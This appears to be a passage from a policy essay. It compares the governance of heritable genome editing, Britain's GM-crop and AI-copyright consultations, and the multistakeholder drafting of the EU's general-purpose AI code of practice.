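The historian Benjamin Hurlbut blames the 2017 committee for failing to draw a clear enough line. Charo, who was a member, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, and her colleague Richard Hynes says that nothing in the report gave him permission. Charo is probably right about He, who must have expected trouble, since he described his work at scientific meetings without mentioning the trial. But a flat prohibition might have made a difference to the people he told about the trial, because they would have known it was a violation rather than a premature experiment with a signed approval form.

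### Exposure and conviction

The plan was to announce the births a month or two after the summit, together with a scientific paper. But in early November, after the twins were born, He Jiankui entered the trial in an official Chinese registry. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published a story on 26 November. The Associated Press, which had been preparing a longer report with the team's cooperation, then released it early.

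More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day of its exposure. On 29 November the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reported. The long debate had helped to create a norm that scientists in China and abroad already shared, so nobody had to spend months working out whether the experiment was acceptable. But the debate had not produced a way to find the experiment. A journalist exposed it by reading a database, seventeen months after the first consent meeting.

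Provincial investigators announced in January 2019 that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision and forged the ethics papers. According to the official account quoted in *Making sense of it all*, his team also sent other people to take blood tests in place of the couples, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. Cohen notes that the authorities released no documents to support the findings. It therefore remains unclear how much Chinese officials knew beforehand.

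On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, one of his colleagues received two years in prison and the other a suspended term of 18 months. All three were convicted of practising medicine illegally because none had a doctor's licence. The AP's *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies* had reported that China outlawed human cloning "but not specifically gene editing". Chinese regulations did forbid the work, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own.

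The norm has more effect on scientists who ask for permission. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness and would seek approval first. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy.

### New laws and a registry

China closed the gap in its criminal law. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison, for up to seven years in the most serious cases. Guidelines from 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing. In the international response, only these changes gave a public authority new power over a laboratory, and China made them without a public vote or citizens' assembly.

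Scientists around the world disagreed about a moratorium. In March 2019, Berg and 17 others, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for countries to commit to one for a fixed period. That month, an expert panel of the World Health Organization (WHO) declined to endorse a moratorium, though it called clinical use irresponsible (Axios, *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework*, 2019). In July, the WHO's director-general urged regulators in all countries not to allow further clinical work until they had properly considered its implications.

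The panel published its governance framework in 2021, and countries are free to use or ignore it. It sets out tools that governments and institutions already have, such as funding conditions, professional guidelines and patent licensing terms. It also works through hypothetical cases, including a clinic that offers embryo editing to foreign clients in a country with little oversight.

The panel also wanted a global registry of research and a way for people to report suspicious research, which might have helped some of those He Jiankui had confided in. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* explains that the resulting registry is a search filter over existing databases of clinical trials. Nobody can register a trial with it directly, and it can miss trials that don't use the expected keywords. It also depends on researchers to declare their work, and He Jiankui declared his only after the birth.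 The panel conceded that publishing all studies would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021).

### The global citizens' assembly

None of this settled how anyone would know that society agreed, a question the 2015 statement had left open. In *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a citizens' assembly of at least 100 people from around the world, who would meet for a week or more to consider whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. The assembly's report would have "no standing in international law", but Dryzek and colleagues hoped it would influence the WHO, governments and companies as a provisional statement of informed world opinion.

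They argued that people chosen by lot would be more diverse than the campaign groups that usually speak for the public internationally, most of which come from rich countries. They also thought lay members could judge competing arguments much as a jury does, because they had no position to defend.

The global citizens' assembly on genome editing appears never to have met, although it had organisers and funding. Corcoran (2020), in *Gene editing*, reported more than 430,000 Australian dollars in research funding to hold the assembly and film it. The organisers planned to hold national exercises first and send some of their members to the global meeting. A Participedia entry still described the assembly as a proposal in November 2022, and *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* later called it "yet-to-be-implemented". The University of Canberra's *Deliberative Documentary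 for a Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* lists the project as finished at the end of 2024 but does not record that any assembly took place.

Some of the national exercises took place. An Australian jury met for five days in Canberra in June 2021 to discuss the conditions under which human genome editing might be acceptable, and Nicol and colleagues report cautious optimism among the members of the public they consulted. In Britain, 21 patients and relatives of people with genetic conditions considered whether to allow embryo editing for serious disease. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, 17 of them wanted a discussion soon and thought the government should consider changing the law. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) records more doubt, with some jurors wanting strong conditions in place first.

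The British jurors all had a personal stake in the question, so we can infer little about the wider population from their majority. But people who live with a genetic disease know things about it that most people in a random sample would not. Dryzek (2025), in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, now argues that random sampling does not necessarily produce a representative conversation. He recommends recruiting some people with a stake and giving extra places to those who hold marginal views. This may improve the discussion, but it would make the result harder to present as the public's judgement.

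### Companies take up embryo editing

By 2026 the people most openly interested in editing embryos were entrepreneurs. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 people in Berkeley, California, held partly to get investors talking to companies. Some participants wanted to prevent disease, and some also hoped to engineer smarter and stronger children. One company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics.

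Origin tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited disorders, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Preventive, a San Francisco company, is doing similar research. Both companies can lawfully experiment on embryos in the laboratory but cannot lawfully use them to start a pregnancy in the United States. Tie argues that it may be time to reconsider the ban on edited babies.

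In June 2026, researchers led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in early human embryos. They found no chromosomal damage but called clinical use premature (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). As editing becomes safer, more of the case against it will rest on the second condition from 2015, that society agrees, and nobody has found a way to test whether it does.

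Opponents have asked for a firmer stop. In May 2025, three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage their field.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI should be easier to control than heritable genome editing in one respect, because only a few companies can train a frontier model, while thousands of fertility clinics have most of the equipment for an experiment like He Jiankui's. But Nicol and colleagues found no country that clearly allows heritable editing, and most of the countries without relevant laws lack the ability to do it. Frontier AI development is lawful in the countries with the most capacity for it.

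Frontier AI training is also easier to detect than embryo editing, which takes a small team and an ordinary clinic. Training needs a large data centre, with land, chips and a great deal of electricity. Neighbours can see the building, but they can't tell what the models inside can do. A group modifying an open-weight model on rented machines would be about as hard to notice as the team in Shenzhen was.

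Heritable genome editing and advanced AI differ most in their incentives. He Jiankui's laboratory had city funding, and he had sought investors for a "genetic medical tourism" business, but he lost his post when the experiment became public, and his best-known contacts quickly distanced themselves from him. An AI researcher who makes a frontier model more capable can expect praise and probably higher pay. Governments that regard AI as a source of economic and military strength also have a reason to protect the work, whereas no government openly had a reason to protect the editing of babies.

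The norm against heritable editing also restricts most biologists very little, because it forbids one recognisable act, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and they can still do nearly all their other research. Recent calls to halt the development of superintelligence set similar conditions of scientific consensus and public support, but they would stop some of the research itself. No single step in training a model is as easy to identify as placing an embryo in a womb.

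## Two British consultations: genetically modified crops and AI training data

In a British government consultation, a department publishes its proposals with a list of questions, takes replies for a few weeks or months, and sorts them for ministers. Britain held unusually large consultations on genetically modified (GM) crops in 2003 and on the use of copyright works to train AI models in 2024 and 2025. Both times, most respondents opposed what the industry wanted, and ministers had to judge how much weight to give their replies.

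### What English law requires

English common law puts no general duty on public bodies to consult. According to Monckton Chambers' *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (2023), they must consult only if a statute requires it, if they have promised to consult or have consistently done so before, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

A body that does consult normally has to follow the Gunning principles, which take their name from a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent. Stephen Sedley, a barrister in the case, proposed them, and the Supreme Court approved them in 2014. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) sets out what they require of the public body:

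- It must consult while the proposal is at a "formative stage", early enough for the replies to influence the outcome.
- It must give enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
- It must allow adequate time for both.
- It must conscientiously take the replies into account when it makes the final decision.

In the 2014 case, Haringey, another London borough, had consulted residents about a new scheme to help people with council tax. As the barrister Mathew Purchase explains, central government offered councils extra grants, with conditions, after Haringey had sent out its consultation paper. The council decided not to pursue the money and did not tell residents about it. The Supreme Court ruled that the consultation was unfair but did not order Haringey to consult again, and the scheme stayed in force.

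Courts can go further and quash a decision that follows an unlawful consultation, as the Legal Action Group notes. Even then, the public body may consult properly and reach the same decision. In 2007 the High Court found serious flaws in a government consultation on new nuclear power stations. Ministers held another consultation, and in January 2008 they again backed new stations.

The duty to take replies into account therefore requires ministers to consider them, but not to follow the majority. Ministers may announce at the start which option they prefer, provided they could still change their minds. The law also does not require respondents to be representative of the population, so a consultation can be lawful even if nearly every reply comes from one trade.

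It is not always clear whether the principles apply. The Legal Action Group describes them as minimum standards that usually apply to voluntary consultations too. But the Court of Appeal has since ruled that a public authority does not necessarily start a formal consultation when it voluntarily asks an interested party for views on a fairly settled proposal (Inner Temple Library's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025)). Officials therefore have some room to ask for views without taking on the full duties.

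### The GM Nation? debate

British shops sold GM tomato paste and cheese in the mid-1990s with little controversy. Opposition grew after North American soya arrived in the late 1990s with GM and conventional beans mixed together, and a long moratorium on commercial growing followed. By 2003 the European Union was preparing a new approval process, and the British government needed a position on whether farmers could grow GM crops. It held a public debate called GM Nation? that summer, while the government's chief scientist oversaw a review of the science and officials assessed the costs and benefits.

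The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how the consultation began with workshops that set the topics. Most participants had not been active on the issue. The organisers then held six large regional debates, meant to prompt smaller meetings that anyone could hold. Estimates of the number of meetings range from 400 to 700. People could record their views on forms in the discussion booklets or on a website, and the organisers received about 37,000 forms.

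They also recruited ten focus groups, leaving out anyone with much knowledge of GM crops or involvement in the dispute. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, so that the organisers could compare its members with the people who had chosen to take part in the open debate.

The final report concluded that people were "generally uneasy about GM" and that there was little support for growing the crops commercially soon. Of the people who returned forms, 86 per cent did not want to eat GM food. Just over half the participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

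### What 86 per cent meant

A survey taken just after the debate found much less opposition. Between 19 July and 12 September 2003, the polling company MORI interviewed 1,363 people aged 15 and over in their homes for the University of East Anglia. MORI set quotas so that the sample would match the population. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent neither supported nor opposed it.

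The debate and the survey asked different questions, so the 50-point gap does not measure self-selection. Someone may not want to eat GM food without objecting to its sale. MORI also asked how acceptable GM food was "to you", which is closer to a question about eating it. Forty per cent of people said it was fairly or very unacceptable, still less than half the share in the debate.

Learning about GM crops may account for some of the remaining difference. People who went to meetings or read the booklets had thought about the subject more than most of the people MORI interviewed, and the focus groups became more worried about the risks over their two weeks. Survey results also varied. MORI had asked the same question in February 2003, when 56 per cent were opposed, and in June, when the figure was 46 per cent. Either opinion changed quickly or the other questions in each survey affected the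 answers. Still, none of these surveys came near 86 per cent, and self-selection is the most likely reason for much of the gap.

If nobody sent in more than one form, about 32,000 people disliked the idea of eating GM food enough to say so, but the debate could not show what share of the other 59 million agreed with them.

But the survey did not show that the public wanted GM crops. In the same interviews, 42 per cent said the risks of GM food outweighed the benefits and only 20 per cent said the reverse. About 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 19 per cent felt confident that the government regulated GM food adequately.

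The organisers first presented the focus groups as a control group which showed that the wider public did not have completely different values from the activists. They played down this claim after Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed it in a letter to *Nature*. The focus groups had fewer fixed opinions and saw more potential benefits, such as cheaper medicines. They did not want the crops grown commercially soon either, but favoured delay over a permanent ban.

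The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, which represented GM companies, complained that campaign groups had orchestrated many of the responses. Campaigners had encouraged their supporters to take part, which is a good reason not to treat 86 per cent as an estimate of public opinion. But people who respond at a campaign group's request can still sincerely hold the views they send in. Orchestration also cannot explain the unease in the focus groups, because the organisers had kept active campaigners out of them.

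An independent evaluation led by Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University (2004) reached a similar judgement. The evaluators found that the debate had failed to engage people not already interested, and concluded that outright opposition among the population was "probably lower" than the findings indicated. Some researchers from the University of East Anglia worked on both the evaluation and the MORI survey, so the two are not entirely separate evidence.

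Other critics objected to the timetable of a couple of months and the £500,000 budget, which the government defended as sufficient. According to the Open University, a more basic problem was that nobody had settled how the debate would feed into policy. Some participants suspected that ministers had already made their decision and were using the debate to hide this.

### Why no commercial crop followed

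Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the decision on 9 March 2004. She saw no scientific case for banning all GM crops, and approved one in principle, a Bayer maize that could survive a particular weedkiller. She opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had tested. In farm trials, fields of those two crops had supported fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, while fields of the GM maize had supported more than those of conventional maize.

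So the government followed the field evidence and approved a crop soon after a debate whose participants had wanted none. It required Bayer to provide more evidence and said the GM industry should pay any compensation to neighbouring farmers who lost money. These conditions were partly a response to public concern, but European rules and the trials also shaped them.

Three weeks later Bayer abandoned the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The company could also expect few customers, because the big British supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. No commercial GM crop followed in Britain. Shoppers and retailers probably did more to stop the crops than the 37,000 forms did.

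The halt covered commercial growing in Britain, but researchers there could still apply to run field trials. According to the Open University, the worldwide area of GM crops expanded significantly, with China and the United States among the important growers.

### The copyright consultation

Companies that train AI models usually copy the text, images and music the models learn from. In Britain this copying requires the rights holder's permission unless an exception applies. The existing exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of data, covers only non-commercial research. From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 the government consulted on four options, including a new exception that it said it preferred. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records how much support each option received.

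| Option | What it would do | Share of respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave copyright law as it was | 10% |
| 1 | Require licences for AI training in all cases | 81% |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Very few |
| 3, the government's preference | Allow data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and require more transparency from developers | 3% |

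The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and the rest by email. An earlier count of the online survey alone had put support for option 1 at 88 per cent, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026).

Most of the responses reflected the views of creators and other rights holders. Many repeated or built on template answers that organisations and individuals had circulated, and officials counted each one separately. The percentages therefore partly measure how well the creative industries had organised, a problem the biotechnology industry had complained about in GM Nation?. Unlike GM Nation?, this consultation had no parallel focus groups of uninvolved people, so it provided even less evidence about the wider public.

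The replies were more useful as information about how each option would work. Individual creators explained that they could not realistically opt out for every copy of every work they had online. Several AI developers also disliked the government's preferred option, but because they thought that if opting out became easy, so many people would do it that the exception would be of little use. They generally wanted option 2. OpenAI feared that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run. Google supported a modified version of option 3, but few people on either side liked the government's compromise.

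The large gap between options 0 and 1 is also somewhat misleading, because many supporters of option 1 were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted developers to reveal what they had copied, so that rights holders could enforce that law. About nine in ten respondents chose one of these two options, both of which would keep the need for permission.

### How the government's position changed

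The dispute moved to Parliament before ministers had published a response. In 2025 the House of Lords tried to add transparency requirements for AI training to a bill on data. According to Mondaq's *Unfinished Works*, the government got the bill through without these requirements by promising a report and an economic assessment within nine months. By May 2025, sources close to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, were describing the opt-out as only one of several options (Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*).

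On 18 March 2026 his successor, Liz Kendall, confirmed that the government no longer had a preferred option. The report cited strong opposition in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and uncertainty about foreign courts. The influence of the responses is hard to separate from that of the Lords and a campaign by famous musicians and writers, especially as many of the same people were involved in all three. The responses clearly made the original plan harder to defend, but the government did not adopt the option that 81 per cent had chosen and continued to consider narrower exceptions, such as one for research. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said ministers were simply declining to make a decision.

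Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and responsibility for the subject moved between departments. In August his government answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply. Phelan had asked for developers to be legally required to disclose the copyright works they train on. Officials wrote that they were still considering what role greater transparency could play.

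On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask who was in charge. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when ministers would launch the consultation they had planned for the summer on digital imitations of people's voices and faces. News Anyway reported on 3 December that the government had still not formally ruled out an exception for commercial AI training. The law on training had not changed almost two years after the consultation on AI training data opened.

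### Developers who train abroad

British copyright law applies only to copying done in Britain. Large AI companies told the consultation that they trained their models elsewhere, usually in the United States, where they argue that training is "fair use", which requires no permission under American law. Option 1 could therefore have become law and still left most frontier training outside its scope, unless Parliament also set conditions for selling the resulting models in Britain.

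A court case showed how much the location of training matters. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but argued that it had not done so in Britain. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the country. Getty dropped its claim about the training at the end of the trial.

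Getty also argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The High Court accepted that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of the works, and it found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Getty appealed. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), the Court of Appeal is not expected to rule until 2027.

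Some rights holders asked the government to require foreign models to comply with British rules before anyone could offer them in Britain. The government declined to change copyright law for these models for now, because developers might withdraw them or delay their release. That would also hurt British start-ups that build on foreign models. These small firms often adapt models in Britain, where copyright law applies to their copying, and they are less able to afford to move the work abroad. A stricter British law on copying would therefore affect them more than companies doing frontier research.

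Foreign courts have put more pressure on those companies. The UK Government counted more than 70 copyright cases in the United States that reportedly involved AI. In one, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Such cases can make training data more expensive and change how companies obtain it, but have not stopped the training of frontier models.

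Delay also had opposite effects in the two British cases. Nobody could grow GM crops commercially without approval, so government delay prevented commercial growing. AI developers needed no British approval to train models in America, and they continued to do so while ministers gathered more evidence.

### Consultations in other countries

Governments elsewhere have held consultations on AI with fewer responses and weaker links to the decision. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three of them. Australia asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI and received 510 submissions. In early 2024, Colombia heard from 73 people about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States received 326 comments on open-weight models.

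| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About nine weeks | Nine days | About five weeks |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Academia, 58% | Individuals, 74% |
| What the government published afterwards | An account of the responses and its plans | The final plan, six days after the deadline | A report with no account of how comments had influenced it |

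None of the governments did much to make the wider public aware of its consultation, although Australia held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated relevant contributions, but they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

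Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments consulted and acknowledged the public without being truly responsive. They also criticise the low response rates, since less than 1 per cent of each population replied. The number of respondents matters less than who they are, however, and 1 per cent is a very demanding standard. GM Nation? would also have failed it, since about 0.06 per cent of the British population returned forms.

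The case that the government responded to consultation is stronger for Colombia than for Australia. The Australian government linked particular concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group, which advised on AI rules until September 2024. That month, the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses, but in late 2025 it dropped the idea of a separate set of AI rules. The consultation therefore had some influence on the agenda but did not lead to a law.

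The American consultation came closest to addressing control of AI research, because it asked for comments on whether the government should restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. Anonymous individuals strongly favoured open models. The agency's report in July 2024 advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. Many of the commenters had taken the same position, but Aaronson and Moreno found no evidence of how the comments had affected the report. If the comments had been decisive, the consultation would have left developers freer to publish their weights.

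A much larger American consultation followed in February 2025. President Donald Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House science office asked the public which policies it should contain. The office received just over 10,000 comments in about five weeks. Many came from artists and writers who objected to AI companies using their work without permission. Companies such as OpenAI asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and for relief from differing state laws.

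*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and support for open-weight models. It also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. It did not address copyright, although Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. The plan was much closer to the companies' requests than to the artists', but the companies' comments may not have persuaded anyone, because the administration had favoured deregulation from the start.

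The plan's purpose had never been open for comment. The science office had asked how to sustain American dominance and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, so anyone who wanted slower development had to argue against the premise. American agencies must take comments seriously when they make binding regulations, but that duty did not apply to the plan because it was a policy document. In September 2025 the office asked for public comments again, this time on which federal regulations were holding AI back.

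## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In those consultations, governments wrote their own plans and asked the public to comment. The European Union (EU) instead asked independent experts to write its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. They drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, in a multistakeholder process with nearly 1,000 participants. The code adds detail to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024.

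### Binding duties and a voluntary code

The Act places its duties on providers, meaning developers that offer a model on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

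These duties are broad, and the Act leaves most of the practical detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, encourages and helps interested parties to write these codes. It may invite all providers and national authorities to take part, while campaign groups, academics and other industries "may support the process". The Act therefore gives the wider public no right to take part. If nobody had produced an adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules.

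Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and others have to show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Act, only formal European technical standards create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows them is obeying the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it says that signatories that follow the code get this presumption.

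The participants had a fairly narrow decision to make. The European Parliament and the member states had already settled the duties, so the code could only spell out how to meet them. The participants could not decide whether anyone should train frontier models at all.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office opened the process with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. From the independent experts who put themselves forward, it had appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce that risk, and how companies should govern it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group.

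The chairs wrote each draft, and participants could comment at online meetings or in writing.

| Version | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | – |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and had three weeks to deal with them. They acknowledged in the second draft that they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding essential details because time was short. Participants then had to comment on that draft over Christmas. The final code came out more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

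Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and a fourth followed the third draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies the workshops by calling providers the code's "main addressees".

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had the final say on whether the code was adequate. Most participants could therefore advise but not decide, which is placation on Arnstein's ladder. Providers also had the power to withhold their signatures, which a voluntary code needs.

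### The list of risks

The code's list of systemic risks determines what every provider of an advanced model must test for. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, the first draft named six types: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

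In the second draft, the chairs divided the risks into a compulsory list and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft then sent member states papers that used identical wording to argue that it should be optional. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, obtained the papers with its German counterpart LobbyControl. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the optional category.

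The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected to the draft, noting that the preamble to the Act gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. Several members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the rules they had agreed to "dangerous, undemocratic" in a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

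The narrower list is defensible. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas quite simple software can discriminate on a large scale. Other parts of the Act cover high-risk uses such as recruitment. But a single model behind thousands of products could spread the same bias through all of them, and the companies that build those products often cannot inspect how the developer trained the model.

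The final code requires every provider of an advanced model to assess four risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This was a partial concession to critics of the third draft, although each provider judges for itself whether it has found such a risk.

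Automated AI research is not one of the four either, although it was the most closely related of the six original risks to the pace of research. A provider may still identify it in the wider process. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence about lobbying concerns discrimination and does not show who, if anyone, asked for automated AI research to be dropped.

### Outside evaluation and measurable targets

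A representative of a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also resisted the rules on external evaluation. They were less successful on this issue. The third draft required an independent assessment before release unless the provider could show that the model was sufficiently safe. The final code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider can forgo outside evaluators if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

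Providers must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. This is a gain for outsiders, but providers still pick the evaluators, who cannot veto a release.

The second draft of the code included preliminary examples of key performance indicators, which would have given regulators fixed measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. The chairs dropped the indicators from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final code. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead, so the AI Office would get more information from companies but have fewer fixed standards to judge them by.

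The heaviest lobbying concerned copyright. Earlier drafts required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft complained that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

### What the code asks of research

A signatory with an advanced model must write a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, states which level the company considers acceptable and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company carries out lighter tests while developing the model and a full assessment before putting it on the market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

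The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The framework must include the company's estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. These estimates give a regulator some warning of where research is heading, which few public bodies had before.

The code also requires companies to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go on developing a model. A company whose process gives outsiders no influence can apparently comply by saying so. The company sets and applies the threshold for acceptable risk. It must have a reason for continuing and show that reason to the AI Office, but it does not need the Office's permission before a training run.

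### Who had the chairs' attention

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on insider interviews and lobbying papers. It reports that fifteen of the companies invited to the provider workshops, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but the investigators' sources said that it did not.

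The other participants mostly attended crowded online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through a polling tool, and the AI Office usually took the ten questions with the most votes. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up to find allies.

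Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said the organisers told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups considered leaving but feared the text would become weaker without them.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission privately that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since the companies invited to the workshops made up less than a tenth of the organisations involved. But being outnumbered mattered little because the process had no votes. Thirty companies meeting with the drafters can explain their positions much better than 350 organisations competing to ask ten questions.

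Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring". He said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of separate workshops.

The better defence is that the companies that must follow the rules know what is feasible. A developer's engineers can explain how long an evaluation takes, or how to give an outsider access to an unreleased model without exposing it to theft. The chairs could hardly have written workable rules on those points without their help. But developers have no special expertise in whether unlawful discrimination should count as a systemic risk, which is a matter of law and political judgement. The AI Office could also have circulated the minutes even though the chairs needed technical advice.

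The evidence that providers had better access is strong, and much of it comes from the Commission. The evidence about influence is more mixed. Two companies asked for a specific change on discrimination and the next draft contained it, so they probably had some influence, though the chairs might have reached the same reading of the Act by themselves. Even if the companies persuaded them, the workshops may not have been decisive, because the papers went to national governments. The companies could also refuse to sign, and one civil society representative said that a code without the big companies' signatures would be "a joke". Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation.

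The code kept external evaluation, which is evidence against the claim that providers simply got their way. The US government also pressed the Commission, but its letter opposing the code became public in late April, so the letter probably did not cause changes that were already in the draft of 11 March.

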